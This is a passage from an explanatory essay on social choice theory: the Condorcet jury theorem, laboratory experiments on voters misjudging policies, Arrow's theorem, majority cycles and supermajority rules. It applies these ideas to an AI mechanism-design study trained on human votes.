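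So a large vote magnifies whatever tendency the voters have. If 101 people each lean slightly towards the wrong answer, their majority is much less likely to be right than one of them picked at random. A big turnout is reassuring only if there is already reason to think the typical voter is better than a coin toss.

### What shared errors do to a large vote

The table assumes that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. A secret ballot does not guarantee this, because voters who never speak to each other may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such common causes usually push errors in the same direction. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that courtroom juries and many expert panels normally rely on shared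 evidence.

The damage can be large even if each voter is as accurate as before. Suppose the evidence is sound 80 percent of the time, and each voter is then right with probability 0.7. The other 20 percent of the time the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.2. Overall, each voter is right 60 percent of the time, as in the last column of the table. But a group of 101 will almost always be right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. The group's accuracy is therefore about 80 percent instead of 98, and adding another million voters would not raise it.

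Theorists have tried to rescue Condorcet's result by applying it separately to each state of the evidence, since voters' remaining errors may be independent once the evidence is fixed. But the theorem then requires voters to do better than a coin toss in every state, and they don't when the evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia concludes that huge electorates are not infallible, and that we can defend only the weaker claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones under suitable conditions.

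Both kinds of vote in the Democratic AI study have this problem. The four human players in a group played the same rounds, so an unusually stingy partner under one rule could lead several of them to vote against that rule. The simulated electorate was far larger, but its members were all copies of one neural network. If that network mispredicts what people like, every copy makes the same error, and adding more copies reduces only the random variation in the votes.

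### Voters who choose the worse game

Researchers can test whether people judge institutions better than a coin toss would, provided they build a choice in which one option is plainly better for everyone. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017) reports such a test with 768 students at Berkeley and Brown. The students played a game in pairs, each choosing to cooperate or defect. A second version of the game added a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. The table shows what one player earns.

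| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaxed | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Taxed | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The tax lowers every number in the table but makes players better off. Without the tax, a player earns 2 points more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 5. With the tax, a player earns 1 point more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get 8.

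A voter has to add up three effects to see this. Starting from mutual defection, the tax takes away 4 points. Switching to cooperation recovers 1 point, and the other player's switch brings 6 more, for a net gain of 3. A voter who only compares the same outcome with and without the tax sees just the loss of 4.

In the main sessions, students played five rounds of the untaxed game, each against a different member of a group of six. The researchers then put them in new groups to play five more rounds of either the taxed or the untaxed game. In some sessions the computer picked the version at random, and 92 percent of choices were cooperative in the taxed game, compared with 16 percent in the untaxed one. In the other sessions the students voted, with both payoff tables side by side on the screen and no time limit. Of the 528 who voted, 53.6 percent chose the untaxed game in their first vote.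 Those who went on to play the taxed game earned an average of 7.74 points a round, against 5.90 for the rest.

The students' main mistake was in predicting each other's behavior. Those who had begun with the untaxed game expected cooperation to be 35 percentage points higher with the tax, but the true difference was 76 points. For a player who intends to make the best choice in each game, the tax is worthwhile only if the difference is more than 50 points, so a vote against it was often reasonable given what these students expected.

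Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the beliefs caused the votes in a further experiment with 192 students. Each student faced a computer that imitated the choices of earlier players. The researchers fixed the student's own choices in advance, so the student had to judge only how the opponent would behave. Half the students saw the record of earlier groups that had cooperated 50 percent of the time in both games. The other half saw groups that had cooperated 17 percent of the time without the tax and 83 percent with it. Support for the untaxed game was 76 percent in the first half and just under 42 percent in the second. Neither distaste for taxes nor concern for the other player can explain that gap, because both halves read the same description of the tax and played against a computer.

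If 53.6 percent of voters choose wrongly, 46.4 percent choose correctly, and their errors are independent, Condorcet's formula gives a group of 101 about a 23 percent chance of picking the better game by majority vote, and a group of 1,001 about a 1 percent chance.

It is less clear how far this result applies to other votes. Dal Bó and colleagues suspect that the general public would do worse, since their students came from elite universities and faced a very simple choice. But they also built the choice around a conflict between a policy's immediate cost and the benefit that arrives when people adapt to it. When the immediate effect and the effect of adaptation are both good or both bad, a voter who ignores other people's reactions will still vote correctly. The result is therefore a warning about policies where the two effects conflict, and the 46.4 percent figure does not measure the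 accuracy of voters in general.

Unfortunately, rules for social dilemmas tend to belong to that class. In the fund game, the AI rule's formula shows the penalty for free riders but not the rule's main benefit, which is that other people start contributing.

### Reforms that win votes by looking better

If voters misjudge how others will react, a designer can either correct them or offer a reform that appeals to them anyway. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tested the second approach in a laboratory in Valencia. Participants played five rounds of the same untaxed game, then chose between keeping it and adopting a reform. There were three possible reforms, and 120 people faced each one. One randomly chosen member's preference decided for the group, and the instructions never used words such as "tax" or "prize".

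One reform was the tax from the earlier study. Another kept the tax and also moved 5 points from anyone who defected alone to the partner who cooperated. The authors call this a priority policy, by analogy with countries that give registered organ donors priority on the transplant waiting list. The last reform dropped the tax and raised the transfer to 8 points.

| Reform | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect | Support |
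|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 27.5% |
| Tax and priority | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 41.7% |
| Priority only | 9 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 70.0% |

A pessimistic voter plans to cooperate after the reform but expects everyone else to keep defecting. Under the tax alone, this voter expects 2 points a round, less than the 5 they get now from mutual defection. They expect 7 with the tax and the priority transfer, and 11 with the priority transfer alone, so they will vote for either of these. They vote for the right policy because they expect to receive the transfer, but once the reform is in force, nearly everyone cooperates and hardly anyone pays or receives it.

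The data fit this account. Under the tax, people who expected little cooperation from others almost never supported the reform, whereas under the priority-only version expectations made hardly any difference to the vote. The top two rows give the clearest comparison, because both reforms yield 8 points when everyone cooperates, yet support differed by 14 percentage points. The jump to 70 percent is harder to interpret because the priority-only reform not only has a bigger prize but also has no tax and yields 9 points under full cooperation, so it is a better policy as well as a more attractive one.

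If people vote before trying two rules, the rules can get very different vote shares even when they produce the same behavior and incomes. Training a designer to maximize such votes therefore rewards improvements to the parts of a rule that voters will notice when reading it, including payments that almost never happen. This served the voters well here, but the vote itself does not guarantee that it will in other cases.

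Only 27.5 percent of the Valencia participants backed the tax, while about 47 percent of the American students had backed the same tax when a randomly chosen member decided. Ghidoni and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the kinds of students involved. Even on the same question, a voter's chance of being right varies with who is voting and with how the better option looks to someone who has not tried it.

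### Learning by living under a rule

Both experiments let people vote again. In one set of Dal Bó's sessions, students voted before each of the last five rounds, and support for the untaxed game fell from 50.8 percent to 28.3 percent. A few rounds were enough to move these voters from just below Condorcet's threshold of one half to well above it. If 71.7 percent of voters are right and their errors are independent, a group of 101 is almost certain to choose the better game. Most of those who still voted for the untaxed game at the end had played the taxed one, and most of that group had seen cooperation rise by enough to make the tax worthwhile.

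In a longer experiment, which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006, people chose freely between two communities in each of 30 rounds. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated it exactly and describe the design in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*. Participants played in groups of twelve, and each community had its own common fund. Members got 20 tokens each and could put any number of them into the fund, which grew by 60 percent and was then split equally among everyone in that community. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of one community simply kept and members of the other could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from the target. Before choosing again, everyone saw how members of both communities had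 fared on average.

In the original study of 84 people, 36.9 percent chose the community with sanctions in the first round, and 92.9 percent chose it in the last. By then, its members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4 tokens a round, while members of the community without sanctions were contributing 3.2 and earning 41.9.

The community with sanctions did worse at first. In the opening round, its members earned 39.2 tokens on average, while the others earned 44.3. Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the target, and it brings little benefit until people start to contribute. Participants who judged by their earnings at that stage would have concluded, from accurate information, that sanctions were a bad idea.

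Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of them, the results met every criterion the team had set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9 percent chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the earnings advantage in that round was too small to rule out chance. More than half of the participants in every laboratory chose sanctions at the start, so the initial reluctance did not reappear. The early loss of income recurred in every laboratory, lasting about five rounds in most and about ten in Valencia.

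These participants each chose a community for themselves rather than voting on a rule for everyone. Anyone who disliked punishment could leave, whereas the losers of a majority vote have to live under the winning rule. The two communities also attracted different people, which may explain part of the gap in earnings. And participants may have copied what successful people did without understanding why it worked. In a commentary on the original study, Henrich (2006) describes how people's tendency to watch those who are doing well can spread the practices of cooperative groups. Voters who learn this way may end up right, but their votes are far from independent.

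### Voting on a description or after a trial

In most public decisions, people have to judge a policy from a description, and evidence from outside economic games suggests they find this hard. *Laypeople have difficulty processing efficiency when assessing environmental policies* (2025) reports six studies with 2,759 French participants, who paid surprisingly little attention to how much a policy achieved. In one set of studies, people thought better of a well-meant but inefficient policy than of a selfishly motivated one that cut carbon emissions dramatically.

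The experiment with the imitating computer suggests that including evidence about behavior in a description helps a great deal. Students who saw that cooperation had risen from 17 to 83 percent mostly voted for the better game without having played it. Such evidence is valuable where a trial would be slow or dangerous. But both halves of the experiment saw genuine records from the same study, and the choice of record was enough to produce opposite majorities. Whoever selects the evidence therefore has a great deal of influence over the result, even if all of it is true.

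Trying a policy avoids that problem only if people try both options. Some of Dal Bó's students started with the taxed game and did well in it, but half of them still voted to leave it. In Valencia, 60.8 percent of people who had started with the combined tax and priority reform voted to abandon it. Such voters have experienced their current policy but still have to guess how the alternative would turn out. Ghidoni and colleagues found the same pattern in people's beliefs. Among those who had voted against a reform, playing under it raised their estimate of cooperation by about 15 points but barely changed their view of the alternative.

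A trial also has to last until behavior settles. Ten rounds would have been more than enough for the taxed game, where cooperation jumped immediately, but barely enough for the Valencia participants who joined the community with sanctions, because they would have voted after ten rounds of mostly lower earnings.

By these standards, the Democratic AI study gathered its votes well, because players had tried both rules and seen how the others responded. They did not need to predict how people would react to a harsh penalty for free riders, a prediction most of Dal Bó's students got wrong. But they could judge only how each rule had worked over ten rounds, with their three partners, from the one position they had occupied.

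## How majority preferences form cycles

When there are three rules to choose from, majority votes may not give a designer an answer, even if voters judge every pair of rules correctly. Suppose three groups divide a fund. Group 1 has 30 percent of the votes, Group 2 has 40 percent and Group 3 has 30 percent, and everyone votes for whichever rule gives their own group more. The table shows the percentage of the fund each group gets under three invented rules and under an equal split.

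| | Votes | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 33.3 |
| Group 3 | 30% | 40 | 0 | 60 | 33.3 |

Rule A beats rule B by 60 to 40, because Groups 1 and 3 both get more under A. Rule B beats rule C by 70 to 30, with the votes of Groups 1 and 2. But C beats A by 70 to 30, because Groups 2 and 3 both get more under C, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

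This is Condorcet's paradox, and the three rules form a Condorcet cycle. The cycle arises even though each voter's preferences are consistent. Group 1 ranks the rules A, B, C; Group 2 ranks them B, C, A; and Group 3 ranks them C, A, B. A consistent voter who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, but only Group 1 holds both of those preferences. The other 70 percent of voters prefer C to A without contradicting themselves.

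The equal split does not resolve the cycle, because it loses to A by 60 to 40 and to both B and C by 70 to 30. Dividing the fund in proportion to group size, so that the groups get 30, 40 and 30, does little better, since that split loses to A and B and ties with C.

Every possible split of the money loses to another. If a group gets any money, the other two would both gain from a new split that shares that money between them. Any two groups hold at least 60 percent of the votes, so the new split wins.

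### A designer that keeps winning

Suppose an AI designer starts from rule A and must propose a rule that beats the current one. It proposes C, which beats A by 70 to 30, then B, which beats C by 70 to 30, and then A, which beats B by 60 to 40. All three proposals won, but the group is back where it started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same general point about cycles, that someone who always moves to the option the majority prefers soon returns to the beginning.

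The designer's record would look excellent, with an average vote share of 67 percent, slightly more than the AI rule in the Democratic AI study won against any of its rivals. Small changes can also produce a loop. Suppose the designer takes 2 points from Group 1 and gives 1 to each of the other two groups, then does the same to Group 2, and then to Group 3. Each change wins at least 60 percent of the votes, but after all three, every group has what it started with.

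This is an inference about what could happen when a designer trains against its own last design, not a reported failure of a real system. HCMD-zero also competed against itself, but in simulation each version beat all the earlier ones, so no loop appeared. In a loop, a new rule eventually loses to an old one. Here that happens at the second step, when B loses to the original rule A. Developers would notice this if they tested each new rule against all its predecessors, but not if they tested it only against the latest one.

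Training against a fixed rival, as Koster's team did, prevents the loop, but the result then depends on which rival is chosen. If the options are A, B and C, a designer that trains against A will settle on C, and one that trains against C will settle on B. Each winner would get 70 percent of the vote against its rival, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that another rule beats it.

### Arrow's theorem

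Perhaps the fault lies in head-to-head voting, and some other way of combining rankings would avoid cycles. Arrow's theorem concerns all such methods at once. In its modern form, it starts from five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
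- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the result ranks it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for any two options depends only on how voters rank those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when a group of two or more people has at least three options. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

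One proof of the theorem uses decisive sets of voters. A set is decisive if the result follows its members' preference whenever they all agree, however everyone else votes. The whole electorate is decisive by the weak Pareto condition. The proof shows that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set.

The fund example shows the key step. Suppose that some method always produces a ranking, and that Groups 1 and 2 together are decisive. Both prefer B to C, so the method must rank B above C. If it ranks A above C, Group 1 prevails alone, because Groups 2 and 3 both prefer C to A. If it doesn't, A must be below B, and Group 2 prevails alone, because Groups 1 and 3 both prefer A to B. Either way, one part of the decisive set defeats everyone else on one pair of options.

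A group that can prevail alone on one pair can prevail alone on every pair. Suppose Group 1 prevails alone on A against C, and there is another option, D. Let Group 1 rank A first, C second and D third, while everyone else puts C above both A and D. The result has A above C, because Group 1 prevails on that pair, and C above D, because everyone agrees, so it must also have A above D. But the other voters can rank A and D either way, and by the independence condition, the result for that pair depends only on how voters rank A against D. So Group 1 settles A against D by itself. Similar steps extend its power to all other pairs, which makes it decisive. Splitting the group in two and repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

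In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) drop Arrow's social ordering condition and keep the other four. They prove that any voting method that meets those four will, for some combination of preferences, produce a cycle that runs through every option. This is worse than a cycle among three options out of ten, which might still leave a fourth that beats everything else.

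### What Arrow's theorem does not forbid

Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting the theorem's other conditions. The practical question is therefore which condition to relax. The theorem does not imply that cycles are common or that any particular group will encounter one, and a group can still reach a decision.

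Majority voting can still produce cycles if we relax unrestricted domain by assuming that voters are selfish. This change seems easy to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if people dividing a pie care only about their own slices, a method does not need to handle voters who would rather have less, and Arrow himself accepted this. But the voters in the cycle among A, B and C are already selfish in this way, so only narrower limits on what people want would help.

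Arrow later defended requiring a full ranking, even when the group needs only a winner, by arguing that a choice should not depend on the path taken to it. In the fund example it does, because if two of the rules face each other and the winner then meets the third, the rule that enters last always wins. Requiring only strict group preferences to be consistent, and not ties, would avoid this problem. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, only oligarchies meet this weaker requirement. The members of an oligarchy get their way whenever they all agree, and each member can stop the group from ranking an option above another that the member prefers to it.

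Many practical voting methods, including Borda's points system, give up independence, and there is a good case for doing so. Under this condition, the group's ranking of A and B cannot depend on where voters place C, even if C is on the ballot and everyone has an opinion about it. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that such an option is not irrelevant in any ordinary sense.

Voters can also provide more than a ranking. If each voter grades every option on a shared scale, with grades such as "good" or "terrible", ordering the options by their median grade satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions, at least when the number of voters is odd. Arrow acknowledged this possibility in a 2012 interview. This approach depends on voters meaning roughly the same thing by each grade. If their standards might be very different, a closely related impossibility result applies.

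### Rules with many adjustable parts

The numbers in rules A, B and C were chosen to produce a cycle, and three other rules might not produce one. But a designer usually chooses from a continuous range of rules, where it is much harder to find one that no majority would vote to replace.

Theorists study majority cycles with a spatial model, which Miller (2014) sets out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. Each adjustable part of a policy is a dimension. In the simplest version, each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. With one dimension and an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner. In 1967 the political scientist Charles Plott showed how demanding the conditions for a Condorcet winner become with two or more dimensions.

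Possible policies can be represented as points on a flat surface, with each voter preferring policies closer to their ideal point. Some straight lines have no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If a policy lies off such a line, moving it straight to the line brings it closer to every voter whose ideal point is on the line or beyond it. With an odd number of voters, these voters are a majority, so the new policy wins. An unbeaten policy must therefore lie on every such line. If three voters' ideal points form a triangle, each side lies along one of these lines, and no point is on all three, so every policy can be beaten.

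Plott's theorem describes the exception. When no two voters share an ideal point, a policy is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters' ideals form pairs, with the two in each pair on opposite sides of the policy along a straight line through it. A small change in one voter's tastes usually breaks this symmetry. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) shows that symmetry is still required in a very large electorate, where the voters who want to move the policy in any given range of directions must exactly balance those who want to move it in the opposite range.

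Most institutions have more than one adjustable part. A tax schedule has a rate for each income bracket, and the family of sharing rules that Koster's team used had two parameters. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2003) describes a university that divides its budget among departments according to criteria such as research quality and student numbers. When the departments vote on the weight of each criterion, every department favors the criteria on which it does well. Voting on the formula then has the same structure as voting on the money, and with three or more criteria it has at least two dimensions.

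### How far a chain of votes can lead

If every policy can be beaten by another, a chain of votes can also lead a group from almost any policy to almost any other, with a majority in favor of every step. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved this for voters who prefer whatever is closest to their ideal point. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to much more general preferences.

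In the fund example, a chain of just two majority votes can lead from the equal split to one that gives Group 2 nearly the whole fund. First, Groups 2 and 3 vote by 70 to 30 to take everything from Group 1 and keep half the fund each. Groups 1 and 2 then vote, again by 70 to 30, for a split of 1, 99 and 0. The other 60 percent of voters, in Groups 1 and 3, were far better off under the equal split.

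McKelvey points out that a chain can even end at an outcome that everyone likes less than the starting point. Suppose the groups may leave money unspent. From the split that gives Groups 2 and 3 half each, a vote of 70 to 30 leads to a split of 1, 51 and 0 percent, and a vote of 60 to 40 then leads to 2, 0 and 1 percent. Each group now has much less than under the equal split, and 97 percent of the fund is unspent.

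*Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1982) sums up the view these theorems encouraged: majority rule almost always breaks down, and when it does, it breaks down completely. Miller thinks this view exaggerates the chaos. Although the lines that divide the voters in half rarely meet at a single point, they usually all pass through a fairly small central region. The smallest circle that touches all of them is called the "yolk". If its radius is r, a policy can lose only to policies that are at most 2r farther from the yolk's center. With r equal to 1, a chain of votes from the center to a policy 20 units away therefore needs at least ten steps. Moving outward at close to that rate requires successive policies to jump back and forth across the center.

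Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that votes move policies towards the center much more easily than away from it. This is reassuring when voters have moderate and overlapping aims, but it offers little reassurance in the fund example, where each group wants all the money and two votes were enough to move from an equal split to an extreme one.

Plott's result applies only to policies in the interior of the available range, but a budget also has options at the edge of that range, such as spending everything on one project. Dutta and colleagues consider three voters who can pay money to themselves or spend it on a shared project. Each coin spent on the project is worth b coins to every voter. If b is more than one half, spending the whole budget on the project beats every alternative. Two voters who divided the money between themselves could not both get more than half of it, so at least one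 of them would prefer the project. This winner, unlike Plott's, survives small changes in tastes. If b is between one third and one half, the project is still worth more to the three voters together than it costs, but every option loses to some other option.

Majority preferences can therefore cycle when rules have several adjustable parts, but they don't have to. Koster's team found no cycles in their tournament of two-parameter rules, although a tournament can only reveal cycles among the rules that take part.

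### What majorities can still rule out

Majority voting can narrow a list of options even when it produces a cycle. On the list of A, B, C and the equal split, majorities prefer each of the three rules to the equal split, though they cannot settle on one of the three. Theorists call A, B and C the top cycle, the smallest set of options that all beat every option outside it. Over a continuous range of policies this narrowing often fails, because McKelvey's chains put virtually every policy in the same cycle.

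Miller proposed a stricter test in 1980. One option "covers" another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers. Rule A covers the equal split, because it beats the equal split, which beats nothing else on the list. But A does not cover B, because B beats C and A does not. By the same reasoning, no rule in the cycle covers another, and all three are uncovered.

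An uncovered option beats every other option either directly or by beating a third option that beats it. Rule A, for instance, loses to C but beats B, which beats C. A covered option has a much weaker claim to be chosen, because some rival beats it and also beats every option that it beats. A designer could therefore discard covered drafts without resolving the cycle among the rest.

The test also predicts where several political processes end up. McKelvey's *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) shows that the uncovered set contains the outcomes of two-candidate elections, cooperation in small committees and strategic voting in legislatures. In the spatial model, the set lies within 4r of the center of the yolk, so it is small whenever the yolk is small. It also excludes any policy that everyone would exchange for another, such as the wasteful split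 of 2, 0 and 1.

The test is weakest for the kind of problem in the fund example. Dutta and colleagues apply it to three voters dividing a sum of money in whole units, which has the same structure if a win requires the support of two groups. They find that every split is uncovered except those that give one voter everything. The equal split, which looked hopeless against A, B and C, is therefore uncovered when every split is allowed. It loses to A, but it beats a split of 20, 30 and 50, which beats A. It was eliminated from the short list because of which rivals happened to be on it.

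The split that gives 99 percent to Group 2 is also uncovered. Epstein (1997), in *Uncovering some subtleties of the uncovered set*, reaches a similar result for voters who care only about their own share, and therefore doubts that the uncovered set can serve as a general guide. When a vote only decides how to divide something, majority preferences can rule out divisions that waste some of it, but very little else.

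## When cycles do not occur, and how often they do

In the cycle among rules A, B and C, Group 1 ranked them A, B, C; Group 2 ranked them B, C, A; and Group 3 ranked them C, A, B. Every cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A needs voters with each of these rankings, because any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter. A voter who belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C must rank the options A, B, C. Similarly, the majorities for B over C and C over A share a voter who ranks them B, C, A, and the majorities for C over A and A over B share a voter who ranks them C, A, B.

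Three options cannot form a majority cycle if all voters agree that a particular one is not the worst, because a cycle requires each option to come last in some voter's ranking. The same is true if all voters agree that a particular option is not the best, or that it is not in the middle. Amartya Sen built a general condition for consistent majorities on this observation in 1966.

Checking options three at a time is enough to detect any cycle, even on a long list. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that any cycle contains a cycle of three, provided no pairwise vote is tied. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

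### When the options fall along a line

The best-known condition that rules out cycles is single-peaked preferences, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options in a line so that every voter has a favorite and likes the others less and less as they get farther from it in either direction. Of any three options on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last, so there is no cycle.

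Suppose five people vote on what percentage of a fund to divide equally, with the rest going to people in proportion to their contributions. Their favorite percentages are 0, 25, 50, 100 and 100. If 50 faces a higher number, the three people whose favorites are 0, 25 and 50 vote for it. If it faces a lower number, the three whose favorites are 50, 100 and 100 do. The middle voter's favorite therefore beats every other percentage, a result known as the median voter theorem. The average of the five favorites, 55, plays no part in the result. If one of the last two voters wanted 60 instead of 100, the average would fall, but 50 would still win. This also limits what voters can gain by exaggerating.

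A natural order among the options does not guarantee single-peaked preferences. Suppose three voters in a town must choose a low, medium or high budget for its public schools. One does not need the schools and ranks the budgets low, medium, high. Another relies on them and ranks the budgets high, medium, low. The third would use the public schools if they were excellent, but would otherwise pay for a private school and want low taxes, and so ranks the budgets high, low, medium. Each budget is some voter's last choice, so no arrangement of the three makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

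### When the voters fall along a line

The town still avoids a cycle. The high budget beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the low budget beats the medium one by the same margin. There is no cycle because we can order the voters from the one who needs the schools least to the one who relies on them. For any two budgets, the voters who prefer the smaller one all come before those who prefer the larger one. Preferences with this property are called single-crossing. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter is in the majority for every pair of budgets, so the majority's ranking is the same as that voter's. The condition suits questions like taxation, where people's views may depend mainly on one trait, such as income.

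*Map of Elections* (2024) points out that both conditions guarantee a Condorcet winner only when the number of voters is odd. An even number of voters can split equally, so the conditions then guarantee only that at least one option loses to no other, though it may tie. This matters for groups of four, such as those in the fund game.

### When one bloc has more than half the votes

If more than half the voters share one ranking, that ranking is the majority ranking. Suppose 51 of 100 voters rank three rules in the order A, B, C. Rule A is then the Condorcet winner, and the other 49 voters cannot create a cycle, even if they all think A is terrible. When the median voter theorem applies, the winner is often a compromise, but a majority bloc can get its first choice without compromising. A majority ranking without cycles is therefore not evidence that the group agrees or that the winner treats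 everyone well.

### How majority rule compares with its rivals

Majority rule works well for some kinds of preferences and fails for others, but in 2008 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved that no other voting rule works well for more kinds. By their definition, a rule works well if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, respects unanimous preferences, nearly always produces a single winner, and keeps the same winner when a losing option drops out.

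Dasgupta and Maskin proved that if any voting rule works well for a given range of preferences, majority rule does too. They also proved that if a rival rule sometimes disagrees with majority rule where majority rule works well, there is some range of preferences for which majority rule works well and the rival does not.

Borda's points system, a rival to majority rule, can change its winner when a losing option drops out, even if preferences are single-peaked. In one example, three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, which are single-peaked preferences with B in the middle. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. If C drops out, A beats B by three votes to two. Majority rule chooses A in both cases.

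The theorem compares ranges of preferences but does not show how often real voters' preferences fall within them. It also depends on accepting that a losing option should make no difference to the result, and this requirement is open to the same objection as Arrow's independence condition.

### Why the fund game produced no cycles

Rules A, B and C gave fixed shares to named groups, so each rule could win the votes of a different pair. The AI designer in the Democratic AI study could not do this, because Koster and colleagues built its network so that a player's position on the list did not affect the payout. The three tail players also had equal endowments, so when they contributed equally, each rule paid them equally and they had the same reason to prefer one rule to another. They held three of the four votes, so their shared ranking was the majority ranking. This explanation is an inference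 from the design of the game, not a finding of the study.

It does depend on the tail players behaving alike. In the example round described earlier, two tail players contributed all their coins, while the third tail player and the head player each contributed half. If the players judge the three standard rules by their payouts in that round, they rank them as follows:

| Player | Best | Middle | Worst |
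|---|---|---|---|
| Two generous tail players | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Strict egalitarian |
| Third tail player | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
| Head player | Libertarian | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian |

These are exactly the rankings required for a cycle. The liberal egalitarian rule beats the libertarian rule by three votes to one, and the libertarian rule beats the strict egalitarian rule by three to one. Only a two-two tie between the strict and liberal egalitarian rules prevents a cycle. A fifth player with the same ranking as either the head player or the third tail player would break the tie and complete the cycle. Equal endowments alone would therefore not have been enough to prevent a cycle.

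The study's tournament gives more direct evidence that one rule was unbeaten. We can think of it as a game in which two contestants each choose a rule from the two-parameter family and try to win as many simulated votes as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither contestant can improve on by changing only their own. Koster and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which both contestants choose the liberal egalitarian rule and each can expect half the votes. If another rule in the tournament could win more than half against it, a contestant would gain by switching, so the liberal egalitarian rule must have been unbeaten in vote share.

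Liu and colleagues studied the same kind of game for a language model's responses, and their theorem supports this reading. They prove that, without ties, such a game has an equilibrium on a single option if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. If there isn't one, the contestants have to choose at random among several options, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Cycles can still occur among the losing options when there is an equilibrium of this kind. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat each other in a cycle, while a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the vote. But a designer looking for a strong rival to train against only needs to know which option beats all the others.

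The liberal egalitarian rule was unbeaten only against the other rules in the tournament, and only with simulated voters. The AI rule, which does not belong to that family of rules, later won a majority of real votes against it.

### Requiring more than a bare majority

Where no option is safe from a bare majority, a group can require a larger majority before it replaces one policy with another. In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed how large it needs to be in the spatial model. In the simplest case, voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a region without holes or dents. If policies have n dimensions, the average of all the ideal points is then unbeaten whenever a change needs more than this share of the vote:

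1 − (n/(n + 1))^n

| Dimensions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 61.4% |
| No limit | 63.2% |

A triangle shows where the figure for two dimensions comes from. Suppose voters' ideal points fill a triangle evenly and the current policy is at its center of gravity. A straight line separates the supporters of any new policy from the current policy. The new policy gets the most votes when this line runs close to the center and parallel to one side of the triangle. A parallel line through the center cuts off a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long, which contains 4/9 of the voters. The remaining 5/9, or 55.6 percent, is the most that any new policy can win.

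Caplin and Nalebuff later extended the ceiling of about 63 percent to many uneven distributions of voters. Roughly, the extension requires that voters be concentrated around one center and thin out smoothly in every direction. This covers a bell-shaped spread of opinion but not a population divided into separate camps.

The three groups dividing a fund are such camps, since each group ideally wants the whole fund and nobody's ideal lies in between. Dividing money among three groups has two dimensions, so the formula would give a threshold of 55.6 percent. But in the 30/40/30 example, any two groups together still have enough votes to meet that threshold.

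At a threshold of 64 percent, Groups 1 and 3 fall short with 60 percent between them, while Group 2 can still join either one to take whatever the other receives. The only unbeaten split therefore gives everything to Group 2. The threshold removes the cycle by giving Group 2 a veto over every change. Above 70 percent, any change needs all three groups, so every split that wastes no money is unbeaten, and the vote cannot determine which of them to choose.

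### How often cycles occur in elections

Suppose three voters rank three options at random, with all six rankings equally likely. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle from A to B to C and back occurs only if each voter holds a different one of the three rankings described at the start of this section, which can happen in 6 ways. A cycle in the other direction requires the other three rankings, which the voters can also hold in 6 ways. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12 in 216, or 5.6 percent.

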